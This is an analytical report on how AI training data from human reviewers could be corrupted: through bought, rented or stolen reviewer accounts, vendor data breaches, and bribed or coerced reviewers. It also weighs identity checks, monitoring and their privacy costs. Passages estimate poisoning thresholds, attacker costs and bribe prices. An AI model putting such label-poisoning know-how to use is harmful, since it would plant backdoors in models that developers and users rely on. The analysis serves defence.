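Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers started their AlgorithmWatch investigation from Facebook posts offering to buy or sell accounts at Outlier and similar companies. A link in one post led to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. Its administrator had a Kenyan phone number and claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

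The reporters joined as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan number soon contacted him, looking to open an account in the name of someone in Spain. The man took Bartolome's address and phone number and began the registration, disguising his own location. Outlier's system then asked Bartolome to upload photo identification. The reporters stopped there, so they never learned whether the account would have worked. The man said he got ten such accounts a day.

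Bartolome also tried to buy an account. A seller asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After Bartolome paid, the seller demanded another $30 for an add-on that he said the account needed, and then another $50. Bartolome gave up, having paid $100 and received nothing. Another member of the group invited him to take part in a credit card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain.

In their second experiment, the reporters posed as an account owner under the Romanian alias "Tudor" and advertised for people to work on Outlier accounts in return for 40% of the earnings. A man in India tried to sell Tudor access to an Indian account for $25. Tudor also talked to six people from Kenya, who all said they could get around the platform's location checks. One showed him a Canadian account that he said he had worked on the week before, and said its owner gave him 50%. Another, a mathematician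 from Nairobi, sent images with dates and project names as proof that he had worked on an Italian account. A third offered a team of workers but said he had no accounts for them because Outlier had blocked 40 of his for fraud.

None of this confirms that an outsider did paid work on someone else's account. The only completed fraud in the story was against the reporters. They received no account, completed no false registration and let nobody work for them. The images from the Canadian and Italian accounts are the best evidence that rentals happen, but people looking for work supplied them, and screenshots are easy to borrow or alter. The figure of ten accounts a day came from a man who was trying to recruit Bartolome. AlgorithmWatch's introduction states that criminal networks are taking over the management of these accounts, but the article concludes only that the people involved may belong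 to such networks.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, that Outlier also uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Verification at sign-up doesn't prevent the genuine owner from renting out the account later, though the behavioral signals and fraud detection could help. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people, which fits the complaint about the 40 blocked accounts.

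### Buyers mostly want wages

Outlier recruits worldwide and pays each worker what is customary in their country, AlgorithmWatch reported. Most data labelers live in low-wage countries, while much higher pay is normal in America and Europe, according to AFP's report on Casilli's research. A worker in Nairobi who received 40% of a $35 hourly rate would earn $14 an hour, and the account's owner would keep $21 without doing the work. The prices AlgorithmWatch heard fit this motive. The Indian account cost $25 because, the reporters explain, few people want one when wages there are so low.

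Kenya also has many people who know the work. Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, had a large operation there until March 2024, when it shut down in the country. For a reviewer who lost that job, renting a foreign account may be the easiest way to return to the work.

People who want wages have a reason to judge carefully. The man with the Canadian account told Tudor that the secret was good work, since poor work gets accounts suspended. A rented account may therefore supply good labels for months, and quality checks alone would give the vendor no reason to look at who is using it. The same would be true of an attacker who worked honestly on every topic except one.

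Business Insider found a much larger market in 2025. Its reporters identified at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to "real and fake" AI training accounts, according to the extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Sellers also advertised supposedly verified accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram. After Business Insider told Meta about the trade, Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content and continued to investigate. The prominent AI training companies all ban the resale of accounts. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had nevertheless struggled for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts and with workers who hid their location. The documents also showed that it had tried to reduce cheating by barring people in some countries from projects. Such a ban probably means that honest workers in those countries can reach the projects only through someone else's account.

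The number of groups shows demand but doesn't measure how many usable accounts change hands. Some of the accounts on offer were fake, and AlgorithmWatch's seller may have had no accounts to sell.

The trade in ride-hailing and delivery accounts is a close comparison. Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* identified 80 Facebook groups trading in driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar apps. The groups had more than 800,000 members in total, though presumably fewer people, since one person can join several groups. Morris (2025), in *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts*, noted an offer to rent out an Uber Eats account for as little as $65. People who rent these accounts avoid the usual background check for drivers. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants often use such accounts, and that friends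 sometimes lend them for free so that they can work. Families share accounts too. By analogy, most people on borrowed reviewer accounts probably just want to earn a living, and a saboteur among them would be hard to identify.

### Breaches at data vendors

Stealing an account usually takes a password or another login credential, and opening one in somebody else's name takes that person's details and documents. Vendors hold both kinds of information and have been collecting more of it. According to Nag (2026), in *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata*, a French report published in October 2026 found that European workers who train AI models often had to give their employers biometric data, which, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak.

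The best-documented recent breach happened at Mercor. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that connects software to AI services. The code collected login credentials from the companies that installed it. Mercor told Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told the affected experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data.

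The size of the theft is in dispute. Mercor (2026) wrote that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report* (2026), an official list of data breaches, puts the total at 21,677 people, or about 0.4% of the network. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. A complaint against Mercor, which the law firm Hausfeld summarizes in *Mercor Data Breach*, lists about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers; about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents; and some 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. These amounts add up to a little over four terabytes, so the complaint, which relies on public reporting, may just repeat the hackers' claim. Mercor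 denies the allegations in the lawsuits against it and calls them speculative, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

If the hackers took interviews and identity documents, those would be more useful for opening false accounts than for taking over existing ones. They also would not necessarily give the hackers access to preference labels. Mercor wrote that the damage to customer data was limited because many of its customers have their reviewers work on the customers' own platforms. In those cases, an intruder would also need to get into the customer's system. Meta still stopped using Mercor after the breach.

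A leak at Sama, an annotation company whose workers have reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses, comes closer to account theft. *Meta Outsourcer Exposed in Massive Credential Leak* (Jacobs, 2026) describes research by the security firm Suzu Labs, which found 118 login entries for Sama's email domain in underground forums and Telegram channels. The entries included readable passwords, 88% of which failed basic standards. Most of the entries came from information-stealing malware, which copies passwords and login tokens from infected computers. Jacobs reports no case of anyone using the logins to enter an annotation platform, and Sama's workers on the Meta project were reviewing video, so the link to preference labels is indirect.

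This malware is common. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, the login company Okta reports finding material from 5,871 infected machines in one free batch of stolen data released in August 2026. The material included session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in. A thief with a valid token may not need the password.

Other breaches show how much information about online workers is already in circulation:

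- In 2020, hackers obtained the details of almost 5.9 million users of Appen, a data vendor that Google formerly used, and somebody later sold them online. The passwords were in hashed form, meaning scrambled so that nobody can read them directly, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Appen Data Breach*.
- Telus Digital confirmed in March 2026 that someone had entered a limited number of its systems, as Constantinescu (2026), in *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft*, reported. The hackers claimed nearly a petabyte of data, or about 1,000 terabytes. Telus Digital sells AI data services, but also customer support and content moderation, so much of that data may have nothing to do with reviewers.
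- The same month, an intruder took data on more than 23 million users of Paidwork, a site that pays small sums for simple online tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Paidwork breach exposes data of 23 million users* (2026), it included bank account numbers and hashed passwords. Paidwork is in a neighbouring business, but the breach could matter to AI vendors if their reviewers use the same password on both sites.

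No public report on any of these incidents describes a thief submitting false labels through a reviewer's account.

### What a stranger with an account still lacks

A working account would let an attacker record judgments, but the vendor and its customer decide which tasks appear. The people who talked to Tudor had this problem. The Canadian account had no tasks that week, and work on the Italian one had ended when the project disappeared. Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily choose a task before they see the conversation in it. An attacker interested in one topic might wait a long time for it to come up and do honest work in the meantime to keep the account.

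The attacker may not know whose model the work is for. Outlier doesn't name its clients, although AlgorithmWatch saw documents indicating that Google and Meta are among them. An attacker who doesn't know the client can't test the finished model to see whether the bad labels had any effect, and can't easily tailor the labels to it. The most efficient laboratory attacks depended on seeing the whole dataset or having a copy of the model, and a reviewer account provides neither.

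An attacker with one account also controls few of the labels, only 0.01% if there are ten thousand equally busy reviewers. The attacker could automate the judging to save time, but vendors audit their contractors for such automation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

Saboteurs would probably find it harder to get enough usable accounts than to pay for them. At the $70 that AlgorithmWatch's seller first asked, 500 accounts would cost $35,000, and they would earn wages as long as they stayed active. But all 500 would have to be real, work on the right project and survive the vendor's fraud checks. Like other buyers, saboteurs could also lose $100 to a seller who delivers nothing.

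### One controller with many accounts

When one attacker controls several accounts, the danger is greater than the number of accounts suggests. An attacker with two of the three accounts that judge a comparison can outvote the honest reviewer, who may then look careless in the record.

How often one person controls most of the reviewers on a comparison depends on the size of the project. Suppose someone controls 40 accounts, the number the man in Kenya said he had lost, and the platform randomly assigns three reviewers to each comparison. That person would hold a majority on about one comparison in 21,000 in a pool of 10,000 reviewers, one in 220 in a pool of 1,000, and more than one in three in a specialist pool of 100. Projects that need rare expertise are therefore the most exposed, although an outsider may find it harder to get 40 accounts onto one.

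Reviewers can't control which tasks they are assigned, but this limits someone with many accounts less, because 40 dashboards also offer 40 chances of finding a task on the right topic. When the vendor closes one account, that person can keep using the others. On projects where experienced reviewers check the work of newer ones, the same person could end up approving their own labels.

However, forty accounts working eight hours a day need 320 hours of labor a day, so the controller must hire people, automate the judging or leave most of the accounts idle. Hired workers would have to know which answers to prefer, and any of them could tell the vendor. The accounts are also likely to have something in common, such as a device, a payment destination or a pattern of working hours. A vendor that finds one account may be able to find the rest, which could be how Outlier found the 40 accounts it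 blocked.

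## Identity checks and account security

Data vendors can check in several ways whether the right person is using a reviewer account. The table below compares five of these checks against the four kinds of account compromise. The entries are inferences from how each check works, because vendors do not publish how many false accounts their checks catch.

| Control | Stolen account | Opened in another person's name | Bought account | Rented account |
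|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face check at sign-up | Misses it | Stops it, unless the named person helps or the forgery is good | Misses it | Misses it |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops password theft but not stolen sessions | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Device and location signals | Often catch it | Catch it if several accounts share a device | Often catch it | Sometimes catch it |
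| Repeated face checks | Catch it | Miss it if the face on file is the outsider's | Catch it | Catch it when the owner is away |
| Screen monitoring | Rarely catches it | Rarely catches it | Rarely catches it | Catches remote control, or instructions on the screen |

Vendors can also limit what each account can do and close suspect accounts quickly, which reduces the damage in all four cases.

### Documents and faces at sign-up

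A vendor can ask a new reviewer for a photo of an identity document and a live picture or video of their face. Software then looks for signs of forgery, compares the two faces and tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

Scale AI appears to have tightened identity checks on Outlier. Under Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), last updated in July 2024, contributors might have to prove their identity "in certain instances". Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which also covers Outlier, allows the company to collect selfies, images of government documents and facial measurements at sign-up "and at regular intervals thereafter". These policies set out what the company may collect, so they don't show how often it checks contributors.

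The face check stops an outsider who has only a leaked name, address and tax number. It can fail if the outsider forges a document with their own photo, and every later face check would then match them to that photo. It also fails when the person named on the document helps with the registration, and it can't prevent the account from being sold or rented later.

The nearest published figures come from ordinary remote hiring. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reports that the security company Material Security counted 2,429 suspected fake applicants who contacted the organizations it monitors over one year. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27, about one in 90, reached onboarding, the stage of offer letters, background checks and equipment requests. These figures don't show how well identity checks work,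 because employers may have turned many of the applicants down for ordinary reasons, and the count leaves out any fakes that nobody recognised.

Material Security saw 41% of these false identities at more than one organization, and one of them at 19. Vendors might therefore catch more false accounts by sharing information. However, many honest reviewers work for several vendors, so the warning sign would be the same face under two names. To detect that, vendors would have to share biometric data with each other.

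### Logins, devices and locations

Phishing is tricking someone into giving their login details to a fake website. Phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, prevent this by replacing the password with a secret key that the reviewer never types. When the reviewer logs in, the website sends a one-time challenge, which the reviewer's device signs with the key. The device only signs challenges from the website's real address, so a fake login page can't get a signature it could use to log in.

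Such a login would have made readable passwords like the ones leaked from Sama useless. It doesn't prevent the theft of session tokens, but vendors can reduce that risk with short sessions and tokens that work on only one device. They also need to protect account recovery, since a thief who can reset the login by email can bypass it. According to Scale AI's policy, Outlier lets people log in with a Google or Facebook account, so the security of a reviewer's Outlier account can depend on how well they have secured their Google or Facebook account.

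No login method can stop people from selling or renting out their accounts, because the owner wants the other person to get in. Scale AI's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors from sharing their credentials or opening a second account. These rules give the company grounds to remove people who break them, but it has to detect the violations first.

The internet address, browser type and device identifiers that a vendor receives at each login can help it detect stolen, sold or rented accounts. These signals also produce many false alarms, because honest people travel, replace their computers and share them with relatives who do the same work. Virtual private networks (VPNs) route traffic through another location, and Scale AI bans contributors from using them to mislead it about where they are. But people also use VPNs for privacy, so a VPN alone is weak evidence of fraud.

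### Checks during the work

To catch a rented account, the vendor has to check the worker's identity during the work. If it asks for a new face check on a random tenth of working days, and each check exposes a substitute nine times out of ten, the chance of detection is 9% a day and a substitute lasts about 11 working days on average. At 40 comparisons a day, the substitute would produce roughly 440 labels, or just under 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000. Without repeated checks, the substitute could continue until the project ended. The calculation assumes that the account's owner isn't available to take the check. An owner who sits in the same room can pass every check, and one who knows the date of the next check can arrange to be there.

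Some vendors go further and monitor workers continuously. Invisible Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers the company's contractors for AI training, allows it to use the webcam during tasks to verify the worker's identity and presence, and to track their eyes. The camera is mandatory on some tasks. This would catch someone who takes over the account between face checks, but not an account owner who stays at the computer and enters whatever judgments somebody else wants, which is a bribery problem.

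Screen monitoring provides evidence of how someone does the work, but not of who is doing it. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the terms Scale AI published for Outlier on 19 August 2026. On monitored projects, the tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. If a reviewer spends 12 minutes on each comparison, the tool captures about a dozen images of it. These could reveal remote-control software, an AI chatbot doing the grading or a message with instructions on which answer to pick. They can't show anything that happens away from the screen, and Scale AI says the tool cannot use the webcam or microphone.

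Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and keeps video for up to 90 days, with some exceptions. Invisible Technologies normally deletes screen recordings and webcam data 14 days after a task. Quick deletion protects reviewers, whose screens may show private messages. It also means a developer who finds suspicious labels a month later will probably have no images to check them against.

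### Limiting and closing accounts

Capping the share of labels each account can supply still works when every identity check has failed. If the cap is 0.1% of a project's labels, an attacker needs at least 50 accounts to corrupt 5% of them. Caps do little on a specialist project with 100 reviewers, where each person has to supply about 1% of the labels and an attacker needs only five accounts.

The vendor can also assign tasks at random, so that an attacker can't wait for a particular topic. It can also prevent any account from approving work that may be its own. Each account should show only the current task, since attacks like RankPoison require access to the whole dataset.

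Material Security found that access to files varied widely between companies. At one where a suspected fake hire had reached onboarding, about 277,000 files containing Social Security numbers were open to every account in the company or to anyone with a link. At another, almost nobody except the owners could see about 15 million source code files. These were ordinary employers, and reviewers usually have much narrower access.

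When a vendor finds a false account, each day of delay allows about 40 more labels from it, or 1,600 if the same person controls 40 accounts. Besides changing the password, the vendor must end any open sessions and, where reviewers work on the customer's own platform, make sure the customer closes the account's login there too. The vendor can pause the account within minutes and keep its recent labels out of training. It can then take longer to decide on a permanent ban or on withholding pay, which do far more harm than a pause if the suspicion is wrong.

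### The FBI's warning about remote workers

The best-documented campaign to get past identity checks targets remote employment in general, chiefly IT jobs, rather than AI reviewing. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (public notice, 13 October 2026) describes thousands of workers controlled by the North Korean state who take jobs at Western companies. The state receives an estimated 85–90% of the revenue. Some of these workers also steal data and extort their employers.

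Companies have become better at detecting the North Koreans, and the FBI says the North Koreans have responded by paying more people to help. These facilitators, many of them Americans under financial stress, appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities, and take drug tests or give fingerprints. Others keep an employer's laptop connected at their home so the work seems to come from there. The North Koreans also pay to use other people's accounts on social and professional networks, which often have years of genuine history.

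The person doing the job may not be North Korean, because some North Korean teams obtain a position and then subcontract the work to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, for a fraction of the salary. An employer could watch such a freelancer do competent work all day without learning who controls the job.

The FBI concludes that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers. It recommends "identity in depth", which means layers of access controls and detection, with identity checks that continue throughout employment. IT, security, human resources and managers should share what they know, because signs that look innocent separately may be suspicious together. One such sign is unusually frequent changes of bank account and address.

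The notice also warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which harm legitimate employees and filter out qualified applicants. Lists of suspicious names are unreliable and can hurt people whose identities were stolen. The FBI asks employers to calibrate detection carefully, review the substance of cases and adjust the system based on the results.

Vendors can't copy all of this advice. An IT employee often works on a company laptop, which the employer can inspect, while many reviewers use their own computers. The FBI also suggests E-Verify, a US government system for checking that employees may work in the country, but vendors can't use it to check a freelancer in Nairobi. Still, paid helpers and subcontracted work closely resemble the rentals that reporters found at Outlier. The FBI's evidence shows that a well-funded organization can get past document,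 face and location checks by hiring real people to pass them, though it doesn't show that any such organization has tried to corrupt AI training.

### The dispute over Outlier

Continuous checks collect a lot of information about people who are mostly honest. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over such data collection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of far-reaching workplace surveillance on a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers.

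According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), two of the complaints went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities. Each complaint concerns an individual worker. A company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with one lead regulator, but Scale AI has no main office there, so the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

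The first grievance is tracking by outside companies. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic, which showed connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics services. The French complaint alleges that one of these services logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Researchers at the French group DiPLab, which worked with noyb, found that the data could be turned into a video replay of a work session.

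The workers also object to the face checks, which they say are invasive and repeated without explanation. noyb says that four contributors asked to see their personal data and got no answer.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters the next day. It said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent for them. According to the company, the tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and make sure people receive the right pay. Contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves on projects that use it. Scale AI also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train its customers' models.

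Scale AI states in its published terms for screen monitoring that it relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR rather than consent, as Popular AI noted. This legal ground requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people affected. Contributors have to click a prompt to share their screens, but Scale AI treats the click only as technical permission. They may refuse and stay on Outlier, but then they can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require monitoring.

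Scale AI also cites legitimate interests as its legal basis for verifying identity. That may be harder to defend for face checks, because the GDPR specially protects biometric data used to identify someone, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to permit its use. Whether the checks are lawful could depend largely on whether workers can choose another method. The company's policy offers an alternative "under certain circumstances" but doesn't specify them.

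The security case is much stronger for repeated face checks than for sharing data with advertising networks. Scale AI has had years of trouble with fraudulent accounts, and a repeated face check is one of the few controls that can expose a bought account. Sending data to advertising networks doesn't help with this, and the company's own policy lists marketing as the purpose. A regulator could reasonably allow the face checks and prohibit the advertising trackers. No regulator had ruled by 3 November 2026, and there are no public reports of a decision since.

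Collecting so much data also increases the harm a breach could do, because Scale AI may keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor last uses its services.

### Most flagged reviewers may be honest

A fairly accurate check can still accuse more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 reviewers and 1% of the accounts are fraudulent. Its check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

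| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest accounts | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

With these invented rates, only 31% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. That share depends heavily on how common fraud is. It would be 70% if 5% of all accounts were fraudulent, and 4% if only 0.1% were.

Repeating the check produces more false alarms. If reviewers are checked once a month and errors are random, more than a fifth of honest reviewers would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice, errors would probably tend to affect the same people repeatedly, such as those with poor cameras or faces that the software matches badly.

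Combining signals, as the FBI recommends, makes fraud detection more reliable. Before any check, the odds that a given account is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A flag from the check above is 45 times as likely for a fraudulent account as for an honest one (90% divided by 2%), so it raises the odds to 45 to 99, or 31%. A weaker signal, only five times as likely for a fraudulent account, raises the probability from 1% to about 5%, which is too low to justify a ban. Three such signals together raise it to 56%, and four to 86%. These combined figures hold only if the signals are independent. An honest reviewer who moves abroad may change location, internet provider and bank in the same week, and those three signals together are little more evidence of fraud than one.

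With figures like these, the vendor should investigate flagged accounts before banning them. At 20 minutes each, the 2,880 cases would take 960 hours, or one week for 24 people. If the investigators clear 95% of the honest reviewers and mistakenly clear 10% of the fraudulent ones, the vendor bans 810 fraudulent accounts and 99 honest ones, so 89% of its bans are correct. That leaves 190 fraudulent accounts active, including 90 that the investigators cleared and 100 that the check missed.

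The investigators need different evidence from what raised the flag. If a bad camera caused a failed face match, a second try with the same camera will probably fail too. If the vendor suspects that the owner has rented out the account, a face check on appeal is useless, because the real owner will take it and pass. A live conversation about recent tasks would be a better test, since an owner who has not done the work will struggle to explain it.

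Vendors should investigate before they ban a reviewer, even if the reviewer doesn't appeal, because some honest people will leave instead of appealing. Invisible Technologies promises human review of fraud flags and account closures. Under Scale AI's screen-monitoring terms, an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single capture. Once countries have written the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account.

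Some weak evidence suggests that wrongful bans happen at Outlier. In Glassdoor's *Disorganized process* (2026), an anonymous worker complained that the platform blocks accounts too aggressively, including those of legitimate users. Another, in Glassdoor's *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project*, reported being permanently banned soon after receiving a perfect quality score. The worker said the ban notice listed violations such as lip-syncing, although the job was editing text. When the worker objected, an automated message said that a human had reviewed the case. Nobody has verified either complaint, and people with a grievance are more likely to post. But at the error rates in the example, a platform with 900,000 reviewers would wrongly flag almost 18,000 in a single round of checks.

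## Bribed reviewers and other willing insiders

A reviewer who takes a bribe still passes every identity check, because they are the person in the vendor's records. Defenders therefore have to examine the reviewer's judgments or change what the reviewer gains and loses by corrupting them.

No public report documents anyone bribing an AI reviewer to change preference labels. AATMF's *Reviewer Bribery & Coercion*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates the risk "critical" but cites no case. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that bribery doesn't happen, because a label someone paid for looks like an honest mistake, and a vendor that discovered one would have little reason to announce it. Many countries require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks, but companies generally have no such duty for corrupted training labels.

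The closest direct evidence comes from the contractor who told Cox in September 2026 that they had sabotaged training by picking the worst outputs. Cox mentions no payment. The contractor said "I did feel guilty about doing this kind of work at the start", which could refer to the sabotage or to training AI at all. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, and the arithmetic supports this. If one of 300 reviewers reverses half of their judgments, 0.17% of the labels are flipped, while the laboratory backdoors that survived reinforcement learning needed 3–5%. On a specialist project with only ten reviewers, one reviewer doing the same would flip 5% of the labels.

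In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported that one of its interns had sabotaged the training of an AI model, according to TechNode's *103 ByteDance employees dismissed for corruption and other misconduct* (2024). Five of the 103 dismissed employees were under criminal investigation for bribery, but TechNode doesn't connect them to the sabotage or give a motive for it. Nothing suggests that the sabotage involved preference labels.

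### Motives other than money

An attacker doesn't need to bribe a reviewer who already wants to do harm out of resentment or ideology. Many data workers are discontented. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Of these, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, 36% believed they were training it to replace their own, and nearly three-quarters worried that AI would spread disinformation. However, respondents to a union survey may be unhappier than most, and worrying about AI is very different from being willing to sabotage it.

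An unpaid saboteur is also hard for anyone else to direct. Ordinary quality checks are good at finding sabotage as crude as that of Cox's contractor, but a bribed reviewer could judge well on every topic except the one the briber cares about.

An attacker can get the same control without paying by threatening reviewers. The attacker might threaten a reviewer's family, or use documents from a data breach to find out where the reviewer lives. A reviewer who has broken the vendor's rules, for example by renting out an account or using AI to do the grading, can also be blackmailed. There are no published cases of AI reviewers being threatened or blackmailed in this way.

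### Reviewers, checkers and managers

The more senior the insider, the more labels one bribe can reach.

| Who takes the bribe | What they can change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer | Their own judgments | Others who judge the same comparisons |
| A second-level reviewer, who checks other people's work | Which judgments pass, and how the people they check judge in future | Reviewers who appeal, or whoever does the next check |
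| A project manager | The guidelines, who works on the project and sometimes the finished labels | Someone outside the project who reads the record of changes |

A reviewer who works 20 hours a week and spends 12 minutes on each comparison produces 100 labels a week. A second-level reviewer who checks ten such people affects 1,000. This person can bias the labels without changing any, because if they keep rejecting honest judgments of one kind, reviewers who need the money will learn to stop making them.

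An internal document that Cox obtained tells second-level reviewers, who look for colleagues using AI, not to explain their suspicions, since cheats could use the explanation to hide better. This is sensible advice against cheats, but it also means that a bribed checker could accuse an honest reviewer of using AI without giving a reason, which makes the accusation harder to challenge.

A manager is probably more expensive to bribe than a reviewer because a manager has a career to lose, but even well-paid managers can be bribed. The US Department of Justice reported that a jury convicted a former Netflix vice president who had taken kickbacks from nine technology companies while approving contracts with them.

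### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) told US regulators that an extortionist had apparently paid several contractors or employees in overseas support roles to copy customer records, which they needed access to for their work. The company said in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that the criminals used cash offers to recruit a small group, then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused to pay and put the likely cost of the incident at $180 million to $400 million.

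At least some of the agents worked in India for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. TaskUs workers there earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source cited in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that lawyers for Coinbase customers allege the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of an account. At those wages, $200 is about ten days' pay.

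The lawyers and TaskUs disagree about how far the bribery spread. The lawyers, citing a former employee, allege that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs dismissed 226 people at the site, and the lawyers say it did so because it couldn't identify everyone involved. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data and calls the allegations entirely without merit.

Coinbase's security monitoring had caught individual agents looking at records without a business need, and the company had fired them. It concluded that the incidents belonged to one campaign only after it received the extortion email. A vendor that removes bad reviewers one by one could likewise miss that the same party is paying several of them.

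The analogy is weaker for detection, because an agent who opens a customer's record for no reason leaves evidence in the access log, while a bribed reviewer opens only the comparisons they are supposed to judge. Criminals could use the stolen records immediately, but a false label has no effect until the developer trains on it, so there may still be time to remove it.

### The bribes to Amazon staff

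The Amazon case is closer to bribing a reviewer because the bribes bought decisions as well as data. The US Department of Justice charged six consultants to Amazon marketplace merchants with bribing at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. One client allegedly paid the consultants $200,000 to get a suspended account reinstated, according to EcommerceBytes. In the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*, a prosecutor says one consultant paid an employee in Seattle more than $18,000 for confidential information.

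Another consultant was a former Amazon employee who knew from his old job whom to approach. According to the IRS, he recruited staff in India and put them in touch with other consultants and sellers. He admitted responsibility for $100,000 in bribes and left the scheme in late 2018, after Amazon had fired some of his contacts. The others carried on until September 2020. An AI vendor with high turnover has many former reviewers and managers who know how its projects work and which of their former colleagues are short of money.

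A merchant who bribed an Amazon employee could see whether the account had been reinstated, and one employee could be enough to do it. Someone who bribes a reviewer can't easily check whether the bribe worked. The reviewer could send a screenshot of each false judgment, but that wouldn't show whether the label was kept after later checks or whether it changed the model. Since the effect depends on thousands of labels, the briber would also need to trust many reviewers, any of whom could take the money and still judge honestly.

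### Favours among academic reviewers

Some corrupt reviewers trade favors instead of taking cash. In a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Michael Littman described collusion rings at computer science conferences. Members tell one another which submissions are theirs, volunteer to review them without declaring the connection, and recommend accepting them. Like the people who review AI outputs, they are real experts giving opinions, and a dishonest opinion about a paper is hard to distinguish from a sincere one.

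Academic conferences make collusion rings easier to run by letting reviewers bid for papers and by relying on only a few reviews for each, so two allies can decide the outcome. People who review AI outputs usually have no work of their own among the outputs they compare, so they have no favour to ask in return. Many also don't know each other. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a sociologist who studies data work says that data workers may meet only in Facebook groups. Having so little contact makes it hard for them to organise for better pay or to form a ring.

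### The price of a bribe

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out in 1974 how to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. They reasoned that a job pays for honesty only if losing it hurts. In a simplified form of their argument, a bribe b becomes tempting when

b > p × V

where p is the chance of detection and dismissal, and V is the value of the job that the person would lose. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour for 20 hours a week and expects another 26 weeks of work has $20,800 to lose. If the chance of detection is 10%, the threshold is $2,080.

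This is the price for somebody with no conscience and no fear of the law, so most people would want far more or would refuse any amount. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the briber won't pay, or will come back later and threaten to expose the reviewer. The reviewer's decision depends on the chance of detection as they see it, which may be very different from the real one. The 10% is only an illustration, since vendors don't publish their detection rates.

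The Coinbase figures fit the model. An agent on $600 a month who expected to stay for a year had $7,200 to lose. With a 10% chance of detection, the threshold was $720, less than the alleged price of four photographs. Even if dismissal had been certain, 36 photographs would have covered the loss.

Suppose 100 reviewers, each paid $40 an hour, label equal shares of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. An attacker who wants to corrupt 5% of the dataset would need to bribe five of them. At $2,080 each, the bribes would total $10,400, compared with $800,000 for the labelling.

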